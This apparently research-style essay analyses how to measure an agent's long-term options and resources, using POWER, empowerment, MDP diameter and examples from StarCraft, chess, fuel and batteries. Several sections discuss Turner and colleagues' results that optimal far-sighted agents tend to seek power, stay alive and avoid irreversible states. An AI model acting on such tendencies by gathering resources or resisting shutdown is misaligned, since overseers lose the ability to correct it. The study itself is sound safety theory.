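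Two agents that depend on the same variable may want it to have different values. Suppose one person wants the robot to end up at the mine and another wants it to end up at the depot. Both have a reason to give it more fuel, since extra fuel never removes a place from its options. But if the tank is empty, each wants the robot to be at their chosen place already. The robot's location affects its options just as its fuel does, but we can't predict where someone will try to put the robot unless we know what they want it for.

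## How can an agent's long-term options be measured?

Grouping states by their options shows which states are equivalent in the long run, but it doesn't always show which are better. For example, with one unit of fuel, a robot at the depot can end up at the depot or the bridge, while a robot at the mine can end up at the bridge or the mine. Neither pair contains the other. To compare them, or to say how much a unit of fuel is worth, we have to assign a number to each set of options.

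### Why counting is too crude

The obvious measure is the number of options an agent has. In the board game Othello, strategy improved greatly once players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, because having more moves is usually an advantage. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) use this example in *Empowerment*, where they look for a single measure of success that would suit any organism or robot. They point out that sugar gives a nearby bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person.

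However, they consider counting actions too simple. Two actions can have the same result, such as turning a page of a book with the left hand or with the right. One action can also have different results on different occasions.

Counting reachable outcomes instead of actions avoids this problem but has others. If the mine has a thousand parking spaces, a robot that can reach the mine has a thousand more outcomes than one that can't, although hardly anyone would care which space it used. If the robot can scratch a million patterns in the dirt at the depot, those outcomes are easy to tell apart but worthless to almost every goal. A count also doesn't measure control. If a storm is about to carry the robot to one of ten places at random, all ten are reachable, but the robot can't choose between them.

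### POWER: an average over goals

Alexander Turner's measure, POWER, weighs options by how well they serve different goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function, which assigns a reward to every state of an MDP, and define the POWER of a state s as

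POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- γ is the discount factor.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to s.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s for that reward function. This is the largest total of discounted rewards that an agent starting at s can expect under any policy.
- E is the average over a probability distribution of reward functions. Whoever uses the measure has to supply this distribution.

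The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already at s and can't change the reward for being there. The fraction in front corrects for totals that grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards adds up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average reward per step, and if all rewards are between 0 and 1, so is POWER.

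Suppose that an agent at s can move to any one of k places, and must then stay there forever. Each place has a reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the rewards are independent of one another. For any particular reward function, the best policy is to go to the place with the highest reward, M, so

V*(s, γ) = R(s) + M × γ/(1 − γ)

and POWER is simply the average value of M. The chance that all k rewards are at most x is xᵏ, so the average of the highest is the integral of 1 − xᵏ from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1). With one place to go, POWER is 1/2, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it finds there. With two it is 2/3, since the agent can take the better one.

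If the places are those the robot can reach from the depot, r units of fuel give it r + 1 possible destinations. If its goals concern only where it ends up, and γ is close enough to 1 that travel time doesn't matter, its POWER is 0.50 with an empty tank, 0.67 with one unit of fuel and 0.75 with two. More fuel means more POWER, so fuel is a resource by this test. It also has diminishing returns, since the first unit adds 1/6, the second adds 1/12, and a third unit on a longer road would add 1/20.

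With independent rewards, though, k/(k + 1) ranks these states in the same order as a count of the options. POWER has an advantage over a count because we can choose a different distribution of rewards. If two parking spaces always have the same reward, the second adds nothing to the average highest reward, and neither does a pattern in the dirt that always has a reward of 0. But POWER ignores near-duplicates and worthless options only if we choose a distribution that gives near-duplicates nearly the same reward and worthless options no reward. Suppose we instead assign independent rewards to all nine combinations of place and fuel. A robot at the depot with two units can then settle in four states, because it can drive to the bridge and back and finish at the depot with an empty tank. Its POWER rises to 4/5 only because having wasted the fuel is now best for some goals.

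POWER accounts for control without any such adjustment. If a storm carries the robot to one of ten places at random, the robot can expect only the average reward, so its POWER is 1/2, the same as if there were one place. POWER also reflects partial access. Turner and colleagues describe a state in which the agent can either stay or alternate between that state and another where it can't remain. For a far-sighted agent, the first state has a POWER of 7/12, or about 0.58, which is more than if the agent had no choice but less than if it could stay in either state.

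The choice of distribution over goals can reverse any ranking of states by POWER. If the only goal we consider rewards being in a scrapyard, a robot that has just entered the scrapyard permanently has the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues also have results that don't depend on choosing a single distribution.

### What "most reward functions" means

Because there are infinitely many reward functions, "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues group each reward function with all the others made by rearranging its rewards among the states. A claim that one quantity is larger than another holds for most reward functions if, ignoring ties, the first quantity is larger for at least half of the members in every group.

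For example, suppose an agent comes to a fork where the left road leads only to a quarry. The right road leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to a farm or a harbour. The agent will stay forever at whichever of the three places it reaches. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these places. The quarry gets the 3 in two of them, so the left road is best in those two and the right road is best in the other four. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, there are three possible assignments. The right road is strictly better when the quarry gets the 0, and the two roads are tied in the other two assignments.

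At least as many reward functions in the family favour the right road as favour the left. If a reward function makes the quarry strictly the best place, swapping the rewards of the quarry and the farm gives another reward function in the same family that makes the farm strictly the best place. Every reward function that favours the left road therefore has its own partner that favours the right road. The argument works whatever the rewards are, because the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left.

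The theorem for far-sighted agents generalizes this argument to agents that maximize their average reward per step. Such agents care only about their long-run behaviour, which Turner and colleagues describe by recurrent state distributions. A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time that an agent following some policy spends in each state in the long run. An agent that settles at the farm spends all its time there. If a path connected the farm and the harbour, an agent could also go back and forth forever and spend half its time at each. This is never strictly better than staying at the place with the higher reward, so the theorem does not need to include it. Recurrent state distributions are close to what Wentworth means by long-term options, since they leave out everything that happens only along the way.

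Let A and B be two sets of long-run patterns that an agent can reach from its present state. The theorem requires that swapping states can turn B into part of A, and that any pattern outside A and B that is uniquely best for some goal shares no states with the patterns in A or B. Then, in every family of rearranged reward functions, at least as many have a best pattern only in A as have one only in B. If A also contains an extra pattern that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse claim fails.

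Far-sighted agents therefore tend to avoid states they can't leave. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who meets a ghost stays in a "game over" state forever, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other long-run patterns. So staying alive is best for most reward functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score. The original theorem is about optimal behaviour, but Turner and Tadepalli later extended this kind of result to agents that aren't optimal, if changing their goals can redirect their behaviour.

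The theorem doesn't mention resources, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents tend to seek power by accumulating them. To apply the theorem to fuel, we would have to show that the patterns available with fuel include a copy of those available without it, plus others. This is easy to show for the robot at the depot, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular random events can make exact copies hard to find.

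The theorem also covers only where agents tend to end up, and the state with the most POWER may not be on the best route there. Suppose an agent can walk to a hilltop or straight to a crossroads. From the hilltop, it can stay or continue to the crossroads, where it must choose between two towns. With independent rewards and γ near 1, the hilltop has a POWER of 3/4, because it leaves three places to settle, while the crossroads has a POWER of 2/3. But two times out of three, one of the towns is the best place to settle, so the agent should go straight to the crossroads. Turner and colleagues use an environment with the same numbers to show that POWER-seeking isn't true by definition.

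### Goals about whole histories

So far, rewards have depended on states, but an agent could also care about how it reached a state. An action-observation history is a record of everything an agent did and observed. Turner has shown that if goals can rank these histories in any way, instrumental convergence disappears.

To see why, suppose that the robot at the depot receives three commands, each "left", "right" or "wait". A command it can't carry out has no effect. If its goals concern only the sequence of places it observes, fuel is very useful. It can produce ten different sequences with a full tank but only one with an empty tank. If we give each sequence an independent random score between 0 and 1, as before, the best available score averages 10/11 with a full tank and 1/2 with an empty one.

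If the record also includes the commands, each of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 series of commands produces a different history, even if the robot never moves. For example, a robot that stays at the depot has a different history after "left, left, wait" than after "right, wait, left". The best available score therefore averages 27/28 whether or not the robot has any fuel. Swapping the scores of the full-tank and empty-tank histories also turns every goal that favours a full tank into one that favours an empty tank. By this test, neither fuel nor anything else is a resource.

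Most of these goals are strange. An agent with one might rank one pointless series of commands far above another for no reason, which nobody would expect of a person or a company. The result therefore doesn't show that real agents have no use for fuel, only that consistent preferences over histories aren't enough to predict that an agent will gather resources. The case for convergence also needs some restriction on goals, for example that they concern the world and not the agent's own commands.

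### Empowerment: options without goals

Klyubin and colleagues avoid the problem of choosing goals by leaving them out. They treat the agent's actions and its sensor as the two ends of a communication channel. The agent tries to send a message to itself by choosing a series of n actions, then reading its sensor n steps later. Its empowerment is the largest amount of information it could send in this way:

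empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the series of actions and S is the later sensor reading. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces our uncertainty about the reading. This amount depends on how often the agent chooses each series, so the formula takes the maximum over all possible probabilities for the series. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel. The probabilities that achieve it are used only to score the state. They differ from the ones that describe how an empowerment-seeking agent would behave, as Salge, Glackin and Polani point out in an introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013).

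If actions always have predictable results, empowerment is easy to calculate. Suppose that the agent can produce k different readings. Once we know its actions there is no uncertainty left about the reading, so the mutual information equals our uncertainty beforehand. This is greatest when all k readings are equally likely, and it is then log₂ k bits. For the robot at the depot, with a sensor that shows its place and a horizon of two steps, the results are:

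| Fuel | Destinations | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |

Fuel is again a resource with diminishing returns. Chance also affects the two measures similarly. If a storm carries a robot to a random place, the robot's empowerment is zero because its actions don't affect the reading. If a robot chooses between two places but goes to the wrong one a tenth of the time, its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and its POWER falls from 0.67 to 0.63.

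### Where the measures disagree

POWER and empowerment can rank risky actions differently because they grow differently with the number of destinations. POWER can't exceed 1 in these examples, so an agent that already has a hundred destinations gains almost no POWER from another hundred. Empowerment rises by one bit every time the number of destinations doubles. Suppose one action leads to a place with four destinations, while another leads with equal probability to a place with one destination or a place with a hundred. The first action has the higher POWER, at 0.80 compared with an average of 0.75 for the second, but the second has the higher average empowerment, at 3.3 bits compared with 2.

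Empowerment also depends on a fixed horizon. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of horizon is arbitrary, and that in some environments empowerment never converges as the horizon grows. Suppose a guard spends every even-numbered hour in a hut and every odd-numbered hour at one of two posts of his choice. Starting from the hut, his empowerment is 1 bit if the horizon is odd and zero if it is even. His POWER, however, approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

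In its original form, empowerment also depends only on the final sensor reading. Suppose an agent visits one of two places in the morning, then goes to one of two other places in the evening and stays there. In one world, its morning choice determines where it can go in the evening. In another, it can make the two choices separately. The second world gives it more control, but its empowerment is 1 bit in both worlds at every horizon. With γ = 0.5 and independent rewards, its POWER is about 0.62 in the first world and 0.67 in the second. Turner and colleagues accept that a version of empowerment based on whole trajectories might solve this problem. POWER also fails to distinguish the two worlds when the agent is very far-sighted, because such an agent cares only about where it ends up.

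Empowerment also depends on the agent's sensor, because Klyubin and colleagues deliberately ignore influence that the agent can't perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, this ability doesn't add to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see the neuron fire. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in predictable environments, calculating empowerment from sensor readings gives the same answer as calculating it from the actual states only if the sensor can distinguish the relevant end states. Empowerment also increases with the sensor's precision. If a robot can stop anywhere along a road, replacing a sensor accurate to a metre with one accurate to a millimetre adds about ten bits. With unlimited precision and no noise, empowerment can be infinite, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). Near-duplicates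 are therefore still a problem, but the sensor now determines which outcomes count as duplicates.

Empowerment has no similar way to discount worthless options. In an example by Klyubin and colleagues, an animal lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. The flash adds to the animal's empowerment whether or not it is useful.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives a more extreme example, about how much control a machine leaves to its user. The user has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. In one setting, the machine blocks all four goals but lets the user flip any of seven switches unrelated to them. At each step the user can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible trajectories, or 9 bits of empowerment.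 In the other setting, the switches don't work, but the user can reach any of the four goals. The user can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all, so there are only 13 trajectories, or 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher in the setting where the user can't achieve any of the goals.

This calculation uses whole trajectories, so the problem isn't only that the original definition uses just the final reading. If we gave independent rewards to the four goals and none to the switches, POWER would be higher for the second setting (0.80 for a far-sighted user, compared with 0 for the first). But if we gave an independent reward to every arrangement of the switches, POWER would be higher for the first setting.

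The two approaches can also disagree when there are no useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which the agent chose one of eight actions and each of the five possible outcomes was a goal. They compared empowerment with a measure of how reliably the agent could achieve each goal, which is similar to POWER but not identical. The average rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures put roughly four out of five pairs of states in the same order, which is too little agreement for one to replace the other.

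### What each measure counts as a resource

With either measure, we can test whether something is a resource by giving the agent more of it, leaving the rest of its state unchanged, and seeing whether its score rises. For POWER we need a distribution of reward functions and a discount factor. For empowerment we need a horizon and a sensor. Suppose that the robot's goals concern only where it ends up, that γ is close to 1, and that the road continues for hundreds of stops beyond the mine. The measures would then classify some possible gains as follows:

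| What the robot gains | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| A first unit of fuel | Resource | Resource |
| A hundredth unit of fuel | Resource | Resource only if the horizon is at least 100 steps |
| Fuel to reach a place that looks just like the depot to its sensor | Resource | Not a resource |
| A working bulb for its lamp | Not a resource | Resource if its sensor detects the light |

Empowerment needs no assumptions about goals, which helps when we know nothing about what an agent wants. But the choice of sensor determines which outcomes count as different, much as the choice of reward functions does. If we give an independent reward to every outcome the sensor can distinguish, empowerment and the reward-based measure rank states identically in simple cases like the robot at the depot.

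POWER is the closer of the two measures to what the convergence claim requires, because agents wouldn't compete over a bulb that is useless for all of their goals. Under POWER, however, whether fuel is a resource depends on the range of goals considered. Both measures also leave out other agents unless the modeller builds their behaviour into the environment.

Both measures treat fuel like any other part of the state. If a robot at the depot has one unit of fuel, a second unit would raise its POWER to 0.75, and so would moving the robot to the bridge without using any fuel.

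## When does the position or arrangement of a good stop mattering?

A free move to the bridge can be worth as much to the robot as a unit of fuel, but most people would call only the fuel a resource. One possible reason, based on Wentworth's proposal, is that an agent with enough time can usually move things to where it wants them, so their present positions have little effect on its long-term options.

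### The StarCraft example

Wentworth's example is StarCraft, a video game in which players mine minerals and gas, spend them on buildings and military units, and try to destroy their opponents' buildings. The map is finite, so a player with enough time can move units anywhere on it, and their current positions don't affect what the player can do in the long run. A player can also tear down a building and put it up somewhere else. Wentworth argues that the only long-term effect of doing this is to leave the player with fewer resources. A player can also change the make-up of an army by losing some units and building others, which uses up resources too. Wentworth concludes that only resources restrict the player's options over a long horizon.

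Rebuilding uses up some of the player's stock, so it also raises the question of how to count goods when an agent loses some in converting them. Moving a unit takes only time, and in this simpler case there is an exact limit on how much the player can lose from a bad position.

### The most that a bad start can cost

The limit comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act in an MDP. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define the diameter of an MDP as

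D = max over s ≠ s′ of (min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)])

Here T(s′ | π, s) is the number of steps an agent following policy π takes to get from state s to state s′. For each pair of states, we find the policy that takes the fewest steps on average. The diameter D is the largest of these averages. For example, on a road with eleven places in a row, D is 10 if an agent can move one place per step in either direction.

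Now suppose that two agents have the same goal but start in different states. The one with the worse start can travel to the other's starting state, which takes at most D steps on average, and then do whatever the other agent would have done from the beginning. It misses only as many of the other agent's rewards as it spent steps travelling, so the difference between their totals is at most

D × (highest possible reward − lowest possible reward)

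however long the horizon. Jaksch and colleagues prove this for rewards between 0 and 1, and note that their results scale with the range of rewards.

*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) proves a tighter limit for an endless horizon, again with rewards between 0 and 1. The advantage of starting in one state rather than another is at most the best achievable average reward per step multiplied by the expected time to travel from the worse state to the better one. If the best policy earns a reward of 1 on only one step in ten, starting ten steps away from a better state therefore reduces total reward by at most 1 in the long run, rather than 10.

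Consider a unit that is 10 steps from a mine and earns 1 for every step that it spends there. The table compares it with a unit that starts at the mine:

| Horizon | Total from the mine | Total from 10 steps away | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 990 | 1% |
| Endless, γ = 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 65% |
| Endless, γ = 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 10% |
| Endless, γ = 0.999 | 1,000 | 990.0 | 1% |

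With discounting, the distant unit yields the same rewards as the other but ten steps later, so its discounted total is γ¹⁰ times the other's. That factor is 0.35 for γ = 0.9, 0.90 for γ = 0.99 and 0.99 for γ = 0.999. A discount factor of γ is roughly equivalent to a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10, 100 and 1,000 steps in these cases.

The distant unit stays 10 behind, but after a thousand steps 10 is a small part of the total. A better drill would help at every step spent mining. If the distant unit's drill is twice as fast, it earns 2 per step at the mine and collects 2(T − 10) over T steps, while the unit that starts at the mine with an ordinary drill collects T. The distant unit is ahead whenever T is more than 20, and its lead keeps growing.

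POWER behaves the same way. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, applying this bound to each of the road's ten steps shows that the POWER of its two ends differs by at most 10(1 − γ), which is 0.1 for γ = 0.99 and 0.01 for γ = 0.999. A very far-sighted agent therefore has practically the same POWER everywhere on the road.

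The result doesn't apply to a robot at the depot with one unit of fuel, because it can't drive to the bridge and still have its fuel. Being moved to the bridge without using fuel is worth something to this robot, however far-sighted the robot is.

### How long is long enough?

A horizon is long only relative to the diameter. Jaksch and colleagues point out that the diameter can be arbitrarily large if some states are hard to reach under any policy. If the only way into a vault is to guess a code, and each guess has a one in a million chance of success, an agent outside needs a million guesses on average. Being inside the vault could make a large difference over any horizon shorter than that, even though the agent can get in eventually.

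A huge number of possible arrangements doesn't by itself make the diameter large. Jaksch and colleagues show that an MDP with S states and A actions has a diameter of at least log S − 3, with the logarithm to base A. An army of 100 units, each in one of 1,000 places, has 10³⁰⁰ possible arrangements. If its commander has ten possible commands at each step, this lower bound is only 297 steps, though the actual diameter could be much higher.

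The limit on the loss from a bad start also assumes that the agent knows the fastest route. Jaksch and colleagues study an agent that has to learn how its environment works. With their algorithm, the agent's total loss compared with one that already knows the best policy grows roughly in proportion to the diameter, D, and to the square root of the number of steps, T. The loss per step still shrinks towards zero, but the total has no fixed limit. For any learning algorithm, there are environments in which the expected loss is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT), so quadrupling the diameter doubles this minimum.

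### Deadlines

With a horizon of ten steps or fewer, the distant unit earns nothing from the mine. A deadline can have the same effect in a much longer game. Suppose the only reward is a prize for being at the mine at step 8. The unit can't get there in time, so it gets no reward, even if the game lasts a million steps. If the prize is for being there at step 12, the distance doesn't reduce the unit's reward.

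This is consistent with the limit, because the diameter is infinite when a reward depends on the time. The state then has to include a clock, and no policy can take an agent from step 9 back to step 7, so some states can't be reached from others.

Recurring deadlines are less damaging. A fire engine that starts the year on the wrong side of the city may arrive late at the first fire. It can then drive to a better place and wait for the next one. Its starting position makes little difference over many fires, but where it usually waits matters a lot because it affects how quickly the engine reaches every fire. If there is one central station and only one crew can use it, two crews have a lasting reason to compete for it. Each crew wants continued use of the station, which is worth something at every step, like the faster drill. Two armies may likewise fight over the only bridge across a river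 even if either could march there in a day.

### Changes that an agent can't reverse

Wentworth's argument depends on the agent being able to undo its actions. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) gives a counterexample from Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A wall with a hole in the middle is a valid arrangement, but a player who starts with a complete wall can never produce it. Including this arrangement among the states makes the diameter infinite. According to the paper, designers often include such states by accident, because working out exactly which ones an agent can reach is difficult and tedious.

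An MDP can also split into separate parts, where an agent in one part can never get to another. Fruit and colleagues note that the best average reward then differs between the parts. Suppose that a river separates two mines, one yielding a reward of 1 per step and the other 0.4, and that the only bridge has collapsed. A unit on the bank with the poorer mine earns 12 less than one on the other bank after 20 steps, and 600 less after 1,000. The loss is 60 per cent in both cases, so a more patient agent doesn't lose a smaller share. Bartlett and Tewari don't offer guarantees for MDPs in general because an agent might start somewhere from which it can't reach the best states.

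The bank the unit is on is a position, but it affects the unit's options forever, so by Wentworth's definition it belongs in the summary f(X) along with the unit's fuel. Some arrangements belong there too. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent is in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase leaves all the material in the room but permanently removes options, so their results suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking it immediately. Both stocks and configurations can therefore matter in the long run, depending on whether the agent can get them back.

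A one-way change may be harmless for a particular goal. In an example by Bartlett and Tewari, an agent can move from one state to another but can't return. Suppose its reward is 0.9 per step in the first state and 1 per step in the second, and each attempt to move has a 10 per cent chance of success. Moving takes ten attempts on average, and the agent receives 0.1 less on each than it would in the second state, so starting in the first state reduces its total reward by only 1 on average. The diameter is infinite because the agent can't return, but it has no reason to go back to a state with a lower reward.

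Bartlett and Tewari therefore define a "one-way diameter", which counts only journeys to the best state for the agent's goal and is 10 in this example. This is enough to work out how much position matters to an agent whose goal we know. But an agent that earned more in the first state would lose something at every step after leaving it. To show that position doesn't matter, whatever the agent's goal, we need to know that the agent can make every journey in both directions.

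### Rivals who use the delay

StarCraft is an odd example in one respect, since a player who took a thousand steps to position their units would probably lose. A lone agent loses at most ten steps of reward from a ten-step delay, but an opponent can use that time to do something permanent.

Players of strategy games call founding new bases "expanding", and they try to do it early. Suppose that a map has twelve mineral deposits and that each player can double the number they hold every ten steps until none are free. If one player starts ten steps after the other, their holdings develop as follows:

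| Step | Early player | Late player | Free deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 30 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

Without an opponent, the late player would have ended up with all twelve deposits, only ten steps later than if they had started on time. With an opponent, they have four deposits instead of the six they would have had if both had started at the same time, and they will earn less for as long as the deposits last. The early player may also be able to use the extra income to build a larger army and take the late player's four deposits.

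A rival can do lasting damage even when distances are tiny. Suppose ore appears at one of two neighbouring places at each step, and a rival always makes it appear where the unit isn't. The unit collects nothing. Over T steps, though, at least one of the places has ore at least half the time, so staying there would have earned at least T/2 from the same sequence of ore. The unit's loss therefore grows in proportion to the horizon, even though the unit is never more than one step from the ore. Jaksch and colleagues mention a general result of this kind by other researchers, who showed that an opponent who sets rewards in response to a learner's past behaviour can make it lose a fixed amount per step indefinitely.

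To extend the limit to games, we would have to redefine the diameter as the time a journey takes when the rival does everything possible to prevent it. If the rival can block the journey altogether, the diameter is infinite. In StarCraft, then, the exact positions of units stop mattering only for a player who can survive long enough to move them.

### Material and placement in chess

Chess players have tried to measure how much position is worth against a rival. A player's pieces, called material, are a stock, and their placement on the board is a configuration. Players express the value of both in pawns.

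Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trace the traditional piece values to the 18th century and compare them with more recent estimates. One set comes from *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which used the results of 10,000 games by the chess program AlphaZero to estimate values for each set of rules it studied. Another is by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, for the middle of the game with queens on the board:

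| Piece | Traditional | AlphaZero | Kaufman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knight | 3 | 3.05 | 3.25 |
| Bishop | 3 | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Rook | 5 | 5.63 | 5 |
| Queen | 9 | 9.5 | 9.75 |

These values ignore where the pieces are. Gupta, Maharaj and colleagues (2023), in *On The Value of Chess Squares*, instead trained a neural network to estimate a value for each combination of colour, piece and square. Tang and colleagues go further and consider the whole board. They define the value of a piece as the change in a chess engine's evaluation when someone removes the piece:

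value of x = E(P) − E(P without x)

where E(P) is the evaluation of position P. They then trained models to predict this value from more than 12 million examples in grandmaster games. A model that knew only the type, colour and square of a piece was wrong by 0.78 pawns on average. Adding a description of the rest of the board reduced the error to 0.65 pawns.

In individual positions, the rest of the board can matter far more than this average suggests. The fuller model values a black bishop at about 4.5 pawns when a chain of white pawns blocks its path, and at 9.5 pawns on the same square in another game where the path is open. The difference is about the value of a rook. Because pawns can't move backwards, an obstacle like this may last a long time, and the bishop can't always get around it by moving.

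Another example shows a rival exploiting a delay. A black piece was far from its best square, and White broke open Black's defences before the piece could get there. Black resigned a few moves later. With no opponent, Black would have needed only a little more time to move the piece into place.

In chess, a tempo is a turn considered as a unit of time. Edward Winter's *Chess Tempo/Tempi* traces the rule of thumb that three tempi are worth a pawn back to at least the 1930s. A note by Dan Heisman in his reprint of an article by Kaufman gives a similar figure, about a third of a pawn per tempo at the start of the game and more later on. But a tempo's value varies a great deal. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Tempo*, whether a player should give up a pawn to gain three tempi in the opening depends on things like how open the centre is and how soon each king can reach safety. These determine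 whether the player who is ahead in tempi can do any damage before the other catches up.

Players can also easily overrate temporary advantages. Kaufman found that having both bishops when the opponent doesn't is worth half a pawn on average. He was surprised it was worth so much, because grandmasters often give up this advantage in the opening to get their pieces out slightly faster, which he thinks is generally worth less.

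An analysis published on the chess site Lichess gives a much lower figure for having the move. If we already know which pieces each side has, knowing whose turn it is helps predict the result only about as much as a hundredth of a pawn would. The author warns that this isn't the value of a tempo. The right to move passes back and forth many times while the material stays the same, so it does little to predict the result. This is close to Wentworth's reason for ignoring the positions of units. A third of a pawn is the better estimate of a tempo's value to a player who can use it at once.

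### Stocks that refill

In the cases so far, agents could use time to correct their positions but not to replace what they had used up. But many stocks refill, and the limit on how much an agent can lose from a bad start applies to any change of state, including one the agent brings about by waiting for a stock to refill.

Suppose the robot has a solar panel and a battery that holds two units, instead of a fuel tank. Moving between neighbouring places uses one unit, and each step of waiting adds one unit until the battery is full. The robot can now get from any of its nine states to any other. The slowest journey is from the depot with an empty battery to the mine with a full one, which takes two moves and four steps of waiting. The diameter is therefore 6, so starting in one state rather than another can be worth at most six steps of reward.

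When the robot couldn't refuel, its states fell into six groups with different long-term options. With the solar panel, it can end up in any of the three places from every state, so there is only one group, and neither its place nor its charge is a resource by Wentworth's definition. In general, the definition allows for resources only where an agent can lose something for good. If the agent can get from every state to every other, all states give it the same long-term options, so nothing counts as a resource.

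The battery's refill rate still limits the robot. A round trip between the depot and the mine takes four moves and uses four units, so it takes eight steps including the waiting. Over 1,000 steps, the robot can make 125 trips. With a smaller panel that took ten steps to supply each unit, a trip would take 44 steps and the robot could make only 22 trips. Starting with a full battery would then save 20 steps, less than half of one trip. The larger panel allows about a hundred more trips over 1,000 steps and about a thousand more over 10,000.

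Sorting states by the places where the robot can end up doesn't reveal this difference, because both robots can reach all three. We have to treat how often something happens as part of the outcome, as the recurrent state distributions of Turner and colleagues do. The panel is then a resource, provided the robot can gain or lose it, while the robot's present charge behaves like a position.

The size of the battery matters too. If the battery holds only two units, the robot can never cross a three-step stretch where it can't recharge, however long it waits beforehand. A larger battery would give it a new long-term option, even if the battery came empty.

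A stock can also refill only if enough of it remains. Suppose that the fish in a pond double in number every year until there are 100, as long as at least two remain. If someone takes 98 of the 100 fish, the pond will be full again in six years, but if they take the last two as well, it will stay empty. Below this threshold, the loss is irreversible, like the collapse of the bridge.

### Energy and money

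This changes what counts as a resource in StarCraft. Over a long horizon, a lone player is limited by how many minerals are left on the map and whether the player can reach them, because a player who spends everything can wait while workers mine more. It is natural to read Wentworth's "resources" as the number of minerals ready to spend, which the game displays, but having those minerals already mined only saves the player time. That time is still very valuable when an enemy is about to attack.

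Omohundro and Bostrom both list energy as a resource, but whether it belongs on their lists depends on the time horizon. For a robot that has to get through one night, the charge in its battery is decisive. Over several years, its initial charge hardly matters, and its options depend on its solar panels and the land they stand on. Over billions of years, sunlight runs out too, because the Sun has limited fuel. Whether to expect agents to compete for energy, and in what form, therefore depends on how far ahead they plan. Patient agents would have more reason to fight over sunny land than over charged batteries.

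The long-run effect of losing money depends on whether a person has an income. Someone who earns 100 a day and loses 500 is five days' pay behind. They may never make up the difference, but it becomes a shrinking share of everything they have earned. In the long run, their pay limits what they can buy. For someone with savings of 1,000 and no income, losing 500 permanently halves what they can buy.

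If the savings earn interest, the money is also a source. Someone who invests 500 at 5 per cent a year and never spends any will have about 2,160 after thirty years, while someone who starts with 1,000 will have about 4,320. The gap has grown from 500 to 2,160, and the first person still has half as much as the second. Waiting makes up for a bad start only when the richer person's advantage doesn't grow in proportion to the two people's savings.

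## How should a good be counted if it can be moved or converted at a cost?

Wentworth argues that the only lasting effect of moving a building in StarCraft is to leave the player with fewer resources. If so, we can measure the difference between two arrangements by the number of minerals it takes to turn one into the other. We can then keep his definition of resources by long-term options without treating every position and arrangement as a separate resource.

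### Comparing states by what they can become

Let (c, r) be a state with configuration c and stock r. The conversion cost κ(c, c′) is the smallest amount of stock that the agent must spend to change c into c′. An agent in state (c, r) that can afford this cost can turn its state into (c′, r − κ(c, c′)). It can then do whatever an agent that started there could do. This gives a way of comparing states without knowing what the agent wants:

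(c, r) is at least as good as (c′, r′) for every goal if r − κ(c, c′) ≥ r′

The comparison assumes that spare stock does no harm, that the agent's goals concern only where things end up, and that the time lost in moving doesn't matter.

A sensible ordering also has to be consistent. If one state is at least as good as another, and that one is at least as good as a third, then the first should be at least as good as the third. This follows from the triangle inequality:

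κ(c, c″) ≤ κ(c, c′) + κ(c′, c″)

In other words, going straight to c″ never costs more than going through c′. To see why this is enough, suppose that r ≥ r′ + κ(c, c′) and r′ ≥ r″ + κ(c′, c″). Then r ≥ r″ + κ(c, c′) + κ(c′, c″) ≥ r″ + κ(c, c″), where the second inequality follows from the triangle inequality.

A list of direct prices can break the inequality. Suppose a haulier charges 10 to go from A to C, but only 3 from A to B and 4 from B to C. Then 7 units at A are enough to reach C through B, so the true conversion cost from A to C is 7. The inequality always holds for κ because we defined κ as the smallest amount needed by any route.

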